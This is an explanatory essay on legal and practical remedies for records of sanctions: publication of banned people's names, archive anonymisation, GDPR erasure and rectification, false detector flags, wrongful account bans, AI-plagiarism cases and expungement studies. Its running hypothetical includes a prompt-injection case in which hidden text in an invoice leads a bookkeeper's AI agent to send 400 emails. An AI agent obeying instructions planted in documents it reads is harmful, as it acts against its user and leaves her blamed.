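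The judges then asked whether publication served a public interest, whether it advanced that interest, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the benefit justified the harm. They quickly answered yes to the first two questions. Fair competition and athletes' health are public interests. Publicity deters doping and makes a ban harder to evade, because organisers and employers know about it.

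The athletes had a better argument on the third point. NADA Austria could have published the cases without names, or told only the sports associations and event organisers. The CJEU thought neither would work as well, because anonymous notices deter less and a professional athlete's possible employers and sponsors also have an interest in knowing about a ban.

On the fourth point, the judges treated the harm as serious. Publication invites disapproval and stigma and reaches a potentially unlimited number of people. Other websites can copy the notice and keep it after the agency has taken it down. The exceptions in the Austrian law were therefore not enough by themselves, because publication could still be disproportionate in the circumstances of an athlete who fitted none of them.

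The agency doesn't have to weigh each case. But if the law's fixed categories can't guarantee a proportionate result, the law must let the agency consider the person's circumstances before publishing, and the agency must do so. The seriousness of the violation matters, and so does the athlete's fame, because well-known athletes have a special responsibility.

The judges were firmer about how long an athlete may be named online. In their view, naming an athlete for longer than the ban lasts is disproportionate. Even with a lifetime ban, continued publication would in principle become disproportionate once the athlete was clearly too old to compete, although the ban formally continues.

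The fourth athlete also won on timing, so a person can complain to a regulator before publication if there are specific signs that it will happen soon. This matters a great deal for online notices because an order to take down a page doesn't remove copies of it.

### What this would mean for a list of banned AI users

A provider that published the names of everyone it had banned, along with the reasons, would be in a weaker legal position than NADA Austria. Austrian law required the agency to publish, whereas the provider would probably have to rely on its own legitimate interests and show that they outweighed those of the people it named.

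An AI provider would also have trouble showing that it needed to publish a user's ban. A doping ban applies across competitions run by many bodies, and a sponsor can't enforce it without knowing about it. A provider enforces its own ban by blocking the account and watching for the user's return. If other providers needed a warning about a dangerous user, it could contact them privately, although that would need its own justification.

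The bookkeeper is not a public figure and was careless once, so any individual assessment that gave those facts proper weight would probably keep her off the list. In version B, a complaint before publication would help her much more than erasure afterwards, because she could show the regulator the invoice with the hidden text before any client read that she was banned for fraud.

The number of bans is another obstacle. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, the work would take 1.9 million hours. A provider could reduce the work by publishing only the most serious cases, which would also be easier to justify.

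If such a list were lawful, the provider would have to remove a name no later than the end of the ban. Many providers' bans have no end date, like the lifetime bans in the Austrian case. Chatbot use has no retirement age that could serve as a cutoff, so the provider would need another one, such as a review after a fixed number of years.

An entry accusing the bookkeeper of fraud might count as data about a criminal offence, even though a doping violation does not. Fraud is a crime for everyone, while doping rules bind only athletes. Private companies can process data about criminal offences only under official control or where the law specifically authorises it. A court might instead treat a breach of a provider's terms as a matter of private discipline. "Sent mass unsolicited emails" would be a safer description than "fraud".

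A more plausible list would cover licensed professionals who had misused AI at work. A statute would authorize it, and a professional body would run it. Clients have good reason to check whether an accountant is currently suspended. The name would come off the public list when the suspension ended, but the body could probably keep its own file for longer. The athletes' case limited how long an agency may publish a name but didn't decide how long it may keep the record internally.

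### The driver in the newspaper archive

Newspapers have stronger protection than agencies or companies, but that protection has limits. In 1994 the Belgian newspaper Le Soir reported that a doctor, called G. in the court papers, had caused a car accident while under the influence of alcohol, killing two people and injuring three. A court gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence in 2000, and he was legally rehabilitated in 2006. In 2008 Le Soir put its archive online for free, and anyone who searched for his name could find the article.

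G. feared losing his patients or his job. In 2010 he asked the newspaper to remove the article or at least his name. Its owner refused, but asked Google three times to remove the link, apparently without an answer. The Belgian courts eventually ordered the publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to replace the name on the website with the letter X and pay G. one euro. Hurbain complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and applies the European Convention on Human Rights.

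That court ruled against him in July 2023 by 12 votes to 5, as Tomlinson (2023), in *Case Law, Strasbourg*, reports. The European Court of Human Rights' *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023) starts from the principle that press archives should stay authentic, reliable and complete, especially when nobody disputes that the original article was lawful. National courts can depart from this only after considering seven factors:

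1. the nature of the information
2. the time that has passed
3. whether the information is still of interest
4. whether the person is well known, and how they have behaved since
5. the harm that continued publication causes
6. how easily people can find the article
7. the effect on press freedom

In this case nearly all of them favoured G. The accident was tragic but had no particular historical interest, and G. was not well known and had been rehabilitated. The free online article had become what the majority called a "virtual criminal record". The newspaper could replace G.'s name with an X on its website without altering the paper archive, and, as Judge Krenc pointed out in a separate opinion, it could also keep the original digital version.

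Judge Ranzoni and four colleagues dissented. They thought the majority should have asked whether there was a pressing need to interfere with a lawful article, instead of weighing two rights against each other as equals. They would have required proof of serious harm. Even then, they thought courts should first try to make the article harder to find, and should look to search engines before newspapers, because search engines make old articles so visible. They also feared that publishers facing repeated requests would agree to changes to avoid the cost of a lawsuit, or leave names out of future reports. And an unimportant person may later become important. If G. had run for office, voters might have wanted to read the article.

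The dissenters have the better general rule. Hiding the article from searches for G.'s name would have solved most of his problem and left the text intact. But Hurbain had opposed that option in the Belgian courts, so it is hard to blame the judges for not choosing it. Ni Chinneide (2023), in *Hurbain v Belgium*, also defends the outcome as a fair balance.

If a newspaper names the bookkeeper, she might eventually be able to have the article anonymised under this case, but not soon. G. made his request 16 years after the article and ten years after his conviction. Krenc stressed that publishers have no duty to anonymise their archives systematically. They need to consider it only when someone asks and can show serious enough harm.

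### American law

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR, and deletion rights come mostly from state law. California's privacy law lets people ask larger businesses to delete their personal information. A business has 45 days to respond and can extend that by another 45. But the right covers only information that the business collected *from* the person, so it would cover the bookkeeper's prompt but not the customers' complaints. The provider could argue that it doesn't cover a safety score either, because the provider's own software produced the score.

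California's exceptions also give companies broad grounds for keeping ban records. A company can refuse to delete information that it reasonably needs for security, which includes resisting fraud and other illegal conduct. It can also refuse in order to comply with a legal obligation or to protect free speech.

US law differs most sharply from European law on publication. In Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn (1975), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not penalise a broadcaster for accurately reporting a name from public court records. California's Supreme Court applied that ruling in 2004 to a man much like G, who had served a prison sentence for his part in the aftermath of a murder and had lived lawfully since. He sued for invasion of privacy when a television documentary told the story more than a decade after the crime, and lost because the facts came from public court records.

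Police in Connecticut arrested Lorraine Martin on drug charges in 2010, and local news outlets reported it. Prosecutors dropped the case, and state law then erased the records and treated her as if she had never been arrested. She argued that the articles still online had therefore become false. In Martin v. Hearst (2015), a federal appeals court disagreed, holding that the law could control how the state treated her but couldn't make a true report of her arrest libelous.

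Under these rulings, an American newspaper or incident database could probably keep an accurate account of the bookkeeper's 400 emails online indefinitely, with her name. A European-style rule that removed sanctioned people's names after a fixed time would face a serious constitutional challenge if it applied to the press. American lawmakers have more room to regulate companies that sell reports about people to lenders and employers, as the seven-year rule for credit reports shows. The bookkeeper would have a stronger case in version B, because a report that she had ordered the emails would be false.

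American law protects readers and historians well but protects people like G. badly. Publishers can choose to remove old names, but nobody can force them to.

### What happens to requests in practice

A right to erasure does little for people if organisations mishandle their requests. In 2025, 32 European data protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests. Nine opened or continued formal investigations, and the other 23 mainly gathered facts, according to the EDPB. The authorities contacted 7,943 organisations, and 764 answered.

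About one in ten organisations responded, so the results may not be typical. Answering was voluntary in many countries, and some organisations may not have answered because they feared an investigation. Public bodies supplied 431 of the answers, and the breakdown by sector has no separate category for AI providers. Most respondents had received no erasure requests in two years.

Almost two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". The EDPB identified seven recurring problems:

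1. Many organisations had no written procedure for handling requests, or had one that was incomplete or out of date. Seventeen authorities raised this.
2. Staff often lacked training, so they could fail to recognise a request or miss the deadline.
3. People received too little information about the right, how to use it, or why the organisation had refused. Thirteen authorities reported this.
4. Some organisations treated the exceptions as automatic. Online newspapers, for example, cited freedom of expression without any record of having weighed the person's interests.
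5. Small organisations in particular struggled to set retention periods. One simply applied its longest period to everything.
6. Many had no specific way to handle erasure in backups, and waited for the next backup to overwrite the old one.
7. Some claimed to have anonymised data when they had only masked part of them.

The fourth and fifth problems would hurt the bookkeeper most, because a request to erase a record of misconduct nearly always depends on an exception or a retention period. Some organisations also confused erasing data with closing an account. This could easily mislead a banned user, because the record of why she was banned remains after her account disappears.

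Organisations tended to refuse either very few erasure requests or more than half of them. Refusing often may be lawful, since the authorities that carried out formal enforcement found most refusals justified, and an organisation with a legal duty to keep its files will refuse many requests. But the EDPB warned that very high refusal rates could be a sign of unreliable assessments.

The penalties in the EDPB's examples were small compared with the GDPR's maximum fine of €20 million, or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher. Finland's regulator fined a parking company €75,000 for several violations, including keeping data it no longer needed, and a court reduced this to €70,000. The Dutch regulator fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring requests. Many other cases end without a penalty because the organisation deletes the data once the regulator gets involved.

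If a provider ignores the bookkeeper's request or refuses it without a proper reason, a complaint to the regulator takes little effort and may get her the erasure she wants. If the regulator sides with the provider, she can challenge the decision in court. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that a court must be able to review the whole decision, including whether the regulator was right about the law and the facts. It rejected the German regulator's argument that judges should check only whether the regulator had handled the complaint properly.

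## Correcting a wrong entry: replacing, annotating or deleting

A record can mislead people about the bookkeeper even when every line is accurate. In version B, for example, the emails went out under her login, but the instruction to send them was hidden in the text of an invoice.

Shared and stolen accounts can both cause actions to be logged under the wrong person's name. If two people in a small office use one login, the log lists the account holder no matter who typed the instruction, and it would also list her if a thief used her password. With a false safety flag, the log lists the right person, but the software misclassifies what that person wrote, for example by treating a novelist's question about poison as a plan to use it.

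### Most flags can be false

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its detector catches 95% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 5,945 flagged users, or 16%, have done anything wrong. Someone who hears that the detector catches 95% of abusers may assume that a flagged user is 95% likely to be an abuser. For that to be true, the detector could flag only about 50 innocent users, or one in 20,000, instead of 4,995. Human review is cheaper than building such a detector. At ten minutes an account, people could check all 5,945 in about 990 hours.

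One person's flags often share a cause, so a second flag can be weaker evidence than it looks. If the detector's errors were independent, about 97% of the users flagged twice would be guilty. But if the bookkeeper's agent reads the same doctored invoice every month, the detector may flag her every month, and a reviewer who sees only the count will mistake one repeated error for a pattern of misconduct.

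### Bans that outlast the accusation

In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on the best-known wrongful account ban. In February 2021 a San Francisco father, whom she called Mark, photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse wanted pictures for the doctor. Google's software flagged the photos as child sexual abuse material, and the company closed his account, which held his email, contacts and family photos. The police investigated and found no crime. Mark sent Google the police report, but the company refused to restore the account.

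The police finding corrected only the police file. Google had applied its own rules, so it didn't have to accept anyone else's conclusion about what the pictures showed.

In the summer of 2025, many Instagram and Facebook users complained that Meta had wrongly banned them, in some cases for child sexual exploitation. The BBC reported in July that Meta had restored three such Instagram accounts after BBC journalists asked about them. Meta admitted an error affecting Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the other complaints were justified. Users should be able to get an appeal read without a journalist's help.

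### Students accused of using AI

Base rates are less of a problem in schools, because using AI on an essay is much more common than abusing a platform. If 300 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, the detector in the example would flag 285 of them and only three or four of the honest ones. Students dispute whether real detectors are that accurate, and whether a score should be enough to convict them.

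In January 2026 a New York trial judge ordered Adelphi University to expunge a finding of this kind. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, had submitted a history essay in November 2024 after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme. The detection service Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated. Newby denied using AI to write it, and his parents ran it through two other detectors, which put the chance that it was AI-generated at zero. The university found him responsible, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop, and kept the report on file.

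The professor then told Newby by email that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and that the office's system seemed to treat students as responsible by default. He encouraged Newby to contest the finding. The official who had issued the finding also handled the appeal and rejected it within two days.

Judge Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding, cancelled the penalty and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. The professor's email had undermined the accusation. The university had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored the results from the other two detectors, and made the right of appeal meaningless. Marber cleared the record without deciding whether Newby had used AI or whether any of the detectors was accurate. The only penalty had been a workshop, but the family spent more than $100,000 on legal costs,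 according to EdScoop's *Student accused of AI plagiarism wins lawsuit against Adelphi University*.

Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, failed to get the same remedy from a federal court in October 2025. The University of Minnesota had expelled him for using AI in an exam, and he sued for reinstatement, more than $4 million and the expungement of his disciplinary record. The law firm LCW's article *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) describes much stronger evidence than a detector score. The examiners had found answers that matched ChatGPT's word for word in places. Yang had submitted a 35-page defence, questioned witnesses before a five-member panel with an advocate's help, and appealed. The judge dismissed the case but did not rule out a new one.

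Courts elsewhere have also reached different results. Tatarstan's Supreme Court ruled that a Moscow university had unlawfully expelled a student whose thesis a plagiarism checker had labelled machine-written. The judges noted that the checker's report gave only a probability, according to *Студентка московского вуза, отчисленная из-за ИИ, доказала свою невиновность* (2026), an article in the Russian teachers' newspaper Учительская газета. Ali's *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* reports that a Dubai court upheld the dismissal of a master's student whose thesis contained fabricated references. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) describes three Dutch cases from last summer, in which the Council of State cleared one student whose thesis contained AI hallucinations but not the other two.

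Some students get a grade overturned without going to court. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown overturned an F through an appeal. These cases reached the news, so they can't show how often schools get it wrong.

### Errors in background checks

*The problem with criminal records* (Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart, 2024) offers a rare measurement of how often records about people are wrong. It compares official state reports on 101 people with two private criminal background checks on each of them, one from a company regulated by federal law and one from an unregulated company.

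The regulated check contained at least one false entry for 60% of the people, and the unregulated check for 50%. The regulated check also omitted at least one real entry for 90% of the people, and the unregulated check for 92%. Some records showed a charge without its outcome, so a dismissed case could look like an open one.

The sample was small and consisted of people with criminal records, so its 60% rate of false entries can't be applied to all job applicants. The result still shows how badly records can degrade as they pass from a court to a data company to an employer. If one AI provider passed a ban to another, there would be fewer steps where errors could enter, but no official record to check the ban against.

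### The right to rectification

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. If the data are incomplete, this can mean adding a supplementary statement.

Whether data are inaccurate depends on their purpose. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam paper, the CJEU held that wrong answers are not inaccurate data, because the paper's purpose is to show what the candidate knew. By the same reasoning, the 400 log lines showing that the bookkeeper's account sent emails are accurate, and she can't have them rewritten. But she can ask the provider to add a statement that the instruction came from the invoice. A field that names her as the source of the instruction is inaccurate, and so is a ban labelled "fraud".

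If she disputes the data's accuracy, she can also make the provider restrict their use while it checks. On a strict reading, this would suspend her ban, because enforcing the ban means using the data. The provider could reply that the GDPR lets it keep using the data where necessary to protect other people's rights.

Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a controller that corrects, erases or restricts data must notify everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the bookkeeper asks, the controller must also tell her who those recipients are. A provider that told another AI company about her ban would have to send that company the correction.

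This duty to notify recipients has gaps. The provider can't notify a stranger who saved a public page. The GDPR also doesn't count public authorities as recipients when they obtain data for a particular inquiry. If the provider had reported her to the police, Article 19 might therefore not require it to tell them about its mistake, though a decent provider would do so anyway.

American law has a narrower version for background checks. A company that sells them must generally investigate a disputed entry within 30 days. If it deletes the entry, the person can have the company notify any employer that received the report in the previous two years, but the person has to name the employers. An applicant who never heard back may not know which ones ran a check.

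### Three remedies in version B

Suppose the provider accepts that the hidden text caused the emails. It can replace the entry, append a correction to it, or delete it.

| Remedy | What a later reader sees | What an auditor can verify | Copies already passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the entry | Only the corrected account, in which the invoice caused the emails | In an ordinary hash chain, that someone changed the entry, but not what it used to say | They still blame her, and now contradict the log |
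| Append a correction | Both versions, if the software shows them together | The original, the correction, their order, and who signed the correction if the log records signatures | They still blame her, but a recipient who looks up the entry number can find the correction |
| Delete the entry | Nothing, or a marked gap | At most that an entry existed and that someone removed it | They still blame her, and the log no longer holds anything to refute them |

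No choice in the table corrects a copy by itself, so the provider has to notify the recipients whichever it picks.

Appending a correction works best for the accountability log, which an operator can add to but not quietly rewrite. However, if a search returns the original entry without the correction, the reader sees an accusation and has no reason to look further. The software should therefore show the corrected version first, with the original underneath for those who need it. The correction should also include the reason and the evidence, because a reader who sees only the label "disputed" can't tell how the dispute was resolved.

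A public web page is different, since few people open its history. It makes sense there to rewrite the text so it no longer blames her, and to add a dated note that the earlier version was wrong.

Deleting the ban and the safety score makes sense once the provider has decided that both were mistaken. They are conclusions about her rather than evidence of what happened, and an annotation such as "fraud: not confirmed" keeps her name next to the word "fraud". Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the CJEU, took a similar view of personnel files in September 2025. MLex's *Storing staff data from an investigative probe is personal data* (2025) describes the Bulgarian case, in which a police officer said that his career had suffered because his employer kept a record of a dropped criminal investigation. Szpunar advised that the employer must erase the record, even though the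 investigation had taken place.

The provider should append the correction, notify the recipients and lift the ban before it deletes anything. It should also let the bookkeeper keep a copy of the evidence in case an old copy of the accusation turns up.

### The crossed-out baptism

In *Bisdom Gent*, the CJEU is considering whether a note beside an entry can count as erasing it. The entry accurately records a baptism and has nothing to do with misconduct, but the dispute raises the same choice between annotating and deleting.

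The complainant was baptised in Ghent on 26 June 1955. In March 2021 he asked the diocese to delete every reference to him from its paper and digital records and to keep no data about the deletion. *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing* (2024), in which the Brussels appeal court (Hof van beroep Brussel) referred the case to the CJEU, quotes the letters that followed. The diocese wrote in the margin that he had left the Church and drew two diagonal lines across the entry. He objected that it was adding data when he had asked it to remove them, and that recording his departure implied he had once joined.

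He complained to Belgium's data protection authority, which ruled for him on 19 December 2023. The Belgian DPA's *According to the BE DPA, a baptized person has the right to* (2023) explains that the authority accepted the Church's legitimate interest in the register. Catholic doctrine allows only one baptism per person, and a record helps to prevent a second. But the register existed only on paper in one parish, so a priest elsewhere could not always check it. The authority also considered keeping all the man's data for life disproportionate after he said he wanted to leave. It gave the diocese 30 days to erase the data.

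The diocese appealed. If it won, it wanted the court to make the authority print a notice of the annulment on the first page of every published copy of the decision, in red and in letters at least as large as the title. It also wanted the authority's web articles about the decision removed completely, although it had defended using a marginal note for the baptism.

In December 2024 the Brussels court put five questions to the CJEU, partly because European authorities had disagreed. Ireland's regulator had let the Church keep its entries and suggested adding a note instead of deleting them. BvD's *Pursuing Religion Is a Fundamental Right, but So Is Data Protection* quotes the suggested note: "No longer wishes to be identified as a Roman Catholic".

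The EU's Catholic bishops set out their case after a hearing in June 2026, in COMECE's *Erasure from baptismal registers* (2026), a paper from the commission that represents them in Brussels. Its argument has several parts:

1. A baptismal register records events, not members. The baptism took place, and leaving the Church later doesn't change that.
2. The register affects what happens next. It also notes confirmations, marriages and religious vows, so without the entry a married man could marry again in church or become a priest.
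3. Each entry names at least five other people: the minister, two parents and two godparents. They have their own interest in an intact record.
4. A safeguard can be necessary without being perfect, so the authority was wrong to dismiss the register because it sometimes fails.
5. Few people can read the register, so keeping the entry does little harm.

COMECE concedes that the Ghent note was badly worded, because "left the Church" makes the register sound like a membership list. French parishes often quote the person's own words instead. COMECE adds that the Church began using such notes only in the 1990s, in response to data protection law.

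The first argument is good against erasing the baptism from the register entirely. It is weaker against hiding the name, because the event can stay on record without it. The second argument requires the name, and is much stronger than the first for someone who might marry or be ordained in the Church. The risk is remote for a man in his seventies who wants nothing more to do with the Church. COMECE replies that nobody can rule out a return, and that some people in France have come back or lied about their baptism.

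Advocate General Laila Medina gave her opinion on 1 October 2026, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Abogada General Medina* (2026). She concluded that the GDPR applies to the paper register because its entries are structured, and that the Church could lawfully hold the man's data before he objected. *So argumentieren die EuGH-Schlussanträge zum Löschen im Taufbuch* (fxneumann, 2026), a post on a German blog about churches and data protection, explains that she considered past and future storage separately, so data held lawfully for decades may still have to be deleted after an objection.

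Medina accepted that the proper administration of the sacraments can be a compelling ground for keeping the data despite an objection. But a national court must decide in each case whether the entry is necessary for that purpose and whether the Church's interests outweigh the person's. The court must consider why the person wants the data erased and how a refusal would affect them, including any emotional distress. If the Church loses, it might still keep the data for public archives or historical research, under strict conditions.

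Medina also answered the question about the marginal note. If the person has a right to erasure, crossing out an entry that people can still read is not enough. The Church must make the data illegible enough that nobody can easily identify the person. It can leave the date and church of the baptism, and it doesn't have to tear out pages.

The Catholic Herald's *EU bishops defend baptismal records against GDPR right to erasure* (2026) reports that the bishops published a reply on 20 November. fxneumann (2026), in *Löschen aus dem Taufbuch*, finds some common ground in it. The bishops agree with Medina that the Church's interest is compelling and that the pages should be kept. They object that she gave too little weight to religious freedom as a right of communities, and that distress is hard to measure objectively. They argue that if a true record had to be deleted whenever it upset someone,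 many other historical records would be at risk. That would be a serious objection to a rule that distress always prevails, but Medina proposed only that courts weigh it.

The judges don't have to follow her. They were still deliberating in early December 2026, and InfoVaticana expects a judgment in 2027 (*El Tribunal de Justicia de la UE resolverá en 2027 si los*, 2026).

If the judges do agree with her, an AI provider that has to erase the bookkeeper's data could not just mark the bookkeeper's entry "closed" and leave the name readable. It could still keep a record that an agent sent 400 emails after reading a doctored invoice. If the judges side with the bishops, providers may argue that their logs record events too. Only part of the bishops' argument would apply to them, because much of it rests on religious freedom, which a provider cannot claim for its ban list.

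## What sealing a criminal record does for the person

Suppose the reckless bookkeeper in version A has repaid the customers and worked carefully ever since. Hiding the entry is supposed to help her find clients again. Nobody has measured whether this works for records of AI use, but economists have measured it for criminal records. People who apply to have a conviction cleared do much better afterwards, but when a state clears records automatically, employment hardly changes on average.

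### Michigan's expungement law

In *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020), J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr studied people in Michigan who had persuaded a judge to clear a conviction. The state gave Prescott and Starr complete criminal histories with the names removed, and they matched these to wage records. The histories included expunged convictions, which researchers normally can't see.

The law they studied stayed the same from 1983 to 2011. Applicants had to wait five years after sentencing or release without a new conviction. They could have only one lifetime conviction, so two minor offences disqualified a person, while a single violent felony often did not. The law excluded sex offences, traffic offences and felonies that could carry a life sentence. Judges could still refuse applicants who met these conditions, though about three-quarters of recent applications succeeded.

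Prescott and Starr studied almost 10,000 people who were convicted between January 1999 and May 2001, received no prison or jail time, and became eligible for expungement five years later. Only 6.5% obtained one in their first five years of eligibility, and the researchers extrapolated that fewer than 12% ever would. Lawyers and advocates told them that many people had never heard of the law or didn't know they qualified. Applicants had to follow 11 separate instructions, which included providing fingerprints, visiting a police station and making several trips to a courthouse. Applying cost about $100, plus travel and time off work.

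Few recipients were arrested or convicted again. Within five years, police rearrested 7.1% of more than 20,000 recipients and courts reconvicted 4.2%, mostly for nonviolent misdemeanours. Across 2009 and 2010, Michigan police made about 6.6 arrests per 100 adults in the state, but only 4.7 per 100 people in a group of recipients from the same period.

Before expungement, these people had already gone five years without a conviction and satisfied a judge, and Prescott and Starr accept that most were very low risk to begin with. The arrest rates therefore don't show that expungement made them safer than their neighbours. Prescott and Starr argue that expungement probably reduces crime further by helping people find jobs and homes, which is plausible, but the arrest rates can't confirm it. The rates do show that Michigan could hide this particular group's records without much danger to the public.

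Prescott and Starr compared each recipient's employment and wages before and after expungement, adjusting for work history and Michigan's economy. Within a year, recipients were 13% more likely to have any job and about 23% more likely to average at least $100 a week. Their average wages also rose by about 23%. Most of the increase came from people with little or no work finding jobs, and women gained much more than men.

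### Who applies, and when

People were especially likely to get an expungement after losing a job or taking a pay cut, so comparing their wages before and after could overstate the effect of expungement. Someone who usually earns $5,000 a quarter might lose her job, drop to $4,000, apply for expungement, then find similar work and return to $5,000. Her wages would have risen by 25% even if no employer ever looked at her record. Statisticians call this tendency to recover after an unusually bad spell regression to the mean.

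Motivation creates a similar problem. Someone who finally works through the 11 instructions is probably also applying for jobs, and might have found work even if the conviction had stayed on file.

Prescott and Starr checked whether motivation or a natural recovery could explain the improvement in employment. Employment turned upward around the date the judge granted the expungement, three to six months after people applied. If motivation or a natural recovery fully explained the improvement, they would expect it to start closer to the application. They also looked at people who obtained an expungement within about a year of becoming eligible. These people probably applied when they did because the waiting period had ended, not because they had recently lost a job, and they gained almost as much as everyone else.

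These checks make the result more believable but leave room for doubt. Looking for work also takes months, so an applicant newly determined to find a job could easily start one around the time the court replies. People who apply almost as soon as the law lets them are also unusual, since fewer than one in ten eligible people obtain an expungement within five years. In *Unmarked?*, Selbin, McCrary and Epstein (2018) earlier found higher earnings among clients of a Californian law clinic that helped people clear their records, but the sample was only 235 people, and they too had all sought help.

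### Records cleared without an application

Some records disappear on a schedule, and the state seals others in bulk, whether or not the person is motivated. Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, examined three such policies by linking court records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and one Texas county to federal tax data.

The seven-year limit in the Fair Credit Reporting Act also stops background-check companies from reporting old charges that didn't end in a conviction, at least for jobs paying less than $75,000. Maryland has a seven-year limit for convictions too, but only for low-paid jobs. The economists looked for a break in the employment trend when records reached seven years under each rule.

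Pennsylvania's Clean Slate law of 2018 required the state to automatically seal charges that didn't lead to a conviction, along with some old minor convictions. Agan and colleagues studied young people who had been charged but never convicted. They compared those whose charges the state sealed in 2019 and 2020 with those whose charges stayed open because they owed court fines or fees.

| Record that disappeared | People studied | Change in the share with any wages that year, in percentage points | 95% range |
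|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour charge without conviction, after seven years | 159,194 | −0.2 | −0.6 to +0.2 |
| Felony charge without conviction, after seven years | 40,540 | +0.1 | −0.9 to +1.1 |
| Conviction in Maryland, after seven years | 110,227 | −0.3 | −0.9 to +0.3 |
| Charge without conviction, sealed by Pennsylvania | 45,877 | +0.4 | −0.2 to +1.1 |

The ranges are calculated from the paper's standard errors, and all four include zero. About 74% of the people in the top row had wages two years before their record dropped off. A 13% rise from that level, as in Michigan, would have been nearly ten percentage points. Prescott and Starr measured employment somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

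The method could miss a benefit that builds slowly as people change jobs, because it looks for a change in the seventh and eighth years. The pandemic also began in the middle of Pennsylvania's sealing programme and disrupted work for everyone. Tax data can't show whether people found better housing or felt less ashamed. But the Clean Slate Initiative, which helped to fund the research, campaigns for automatic sealing, so it had no reason to want this result.

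Onal's 2022 study of states that had introduced automatic expungement found no statistically significant effects. CLEAR (2026), a US Labor Department service that reviews employment research, rated the study's causal evidence as moderate. New Zealand conceals the records of people who complete seven years without a conviction. Eligible people there were no more likely to have a job afterwards, although their monthly earnings rose by about 2 to 2.5%.

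San Joaquin County in California offers the most direct comparison between people who applied and people who didn't. Under Proposition 47, a 2014 ballot measure, the county reduced old felony convictions to misdemeanours in an almost random order, and most people had not requested it. In *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*, Agan, Garin and colleagues (2023) found better employment among people who had probably requested their reduction, but no gain among the larger group who had not. In a Cato Institute brief, they report that the requesters' gains resembled those in earlier studies, and that they can rule out gains of that size for everyone.

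They attribute the contrast to selection, because people request a reduction as part of a wider effort to find work. Some people may also apply because a particular job depends on it, and for them the record is the obstacle. In that case, clearing records did cause part of Michigan's gain, but a state that clears everyone's record still shouldn't expect the same gain for everyone. A reduction is also a weaker remedy than sealing, because the conviction stays visible as a misdemeanour.

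Gig work did increase in the seven-year study. The share of people earning money through gig platforms, mostly ride-hailing apps, more than doubled in the year after a record passed the seven-year mark, rising 0.4 percentage points from 0.3%. The platforms check every applicant's record but require little else. The increase came mainly from people with convictions, and it appeared even in states where companies may report convictions of any age, so the platforms were probably applying their own seven-year cutoff.

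### Whether the record really disappears

Sealing can't help anyone if the record stays visible. Colleen Chien, a law professor at Berkeley, uses the term "second chance gap" for the difference between the number of people who qualify for relief and the number who get it. Automation is meant to close this gap. According to Chien's *Clean Slate, Dirty Data* (2025), around half of American states have laws that require them to suppress eligible records automatically.

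The algorithms depend on old court data, which is often incomplete. Chien (2020) warned in *America's Paper Prisons* that bad data and unpaid debts could leave "second second chance gaps" even after automation. She also pointed out that clearing only minor offences can widen racial disparities among people with records while narrowing them in the whole population.

Her later audit covered automatic sealing of charges without a conviction in five states. In two of them, Pennsylvania and Nebraska, as many as one in three eligible charges may have been left unsealed, according to Clean Slate Initiative's *New Research Demonstrates How Automated Sealing Laws are Living up to Their Promise*. The true share may be lower, because court files don't always show who is eligible. Even if one in three was missed, both states sealed a far larger share than Michigan's 6.5%.

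The Initiative, which funded the audit, also reports that 98% of the charges the states had suppressed did not appear in commercial background checks. Agan and colleagues obtained one large company's checks, covering more than 11 million charges, and found that none of the charges without a conviction was more than seven years old. Both findings suggest that regulated companies mostly obey the rules once an official record changes.

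Those rules don't cover many other copies. Sarah Lageson, a sociologist who found frequent errors when comparing official and private records, has written about how hard it is to erase the digital traces of criminal cases. A website that bought a court's data before the sealing order may still display the record, and an employer can find it with a free search. Corda and Lageson, in *Chasing a Clean Slate*, caution that technology may undermine record clearing even where the process is automated. *Criminal data function creep* traces the problem to companies that turn information collected for court cases into background reports and risk scores. Automated matching makes it harder for people to see where an entry came from or to challenge it.

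These private copies probably don't account for most of the missing benefit. Agan and colleagues surveyed hiring professionals who knew how their firms ran checks, and 78% to 85% of the checks went through outside agencies. Surviving copies would cancel out the effect of sealing only if most employers also did their own searches. But a single old web page could cancel it out for someone in a small town.

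People may also not know that the state has cleared their record, and so never apply for jobs they could now get. Clean Slate Initiative's *Unlocking the Full Promise of Clean Slate* reports, from interviews with 105 eligible people, that this uncertainty can hold people back. In a small trial described in *Paper Prisons' Digital Juneteenth Pre-Pilot*, Chien (2026) emailed Californians about records the state had already cleared. Of the 50 whose emails didn't bounce, 21 replied, and 12 of those asked for further help, such as a letter to an employer.

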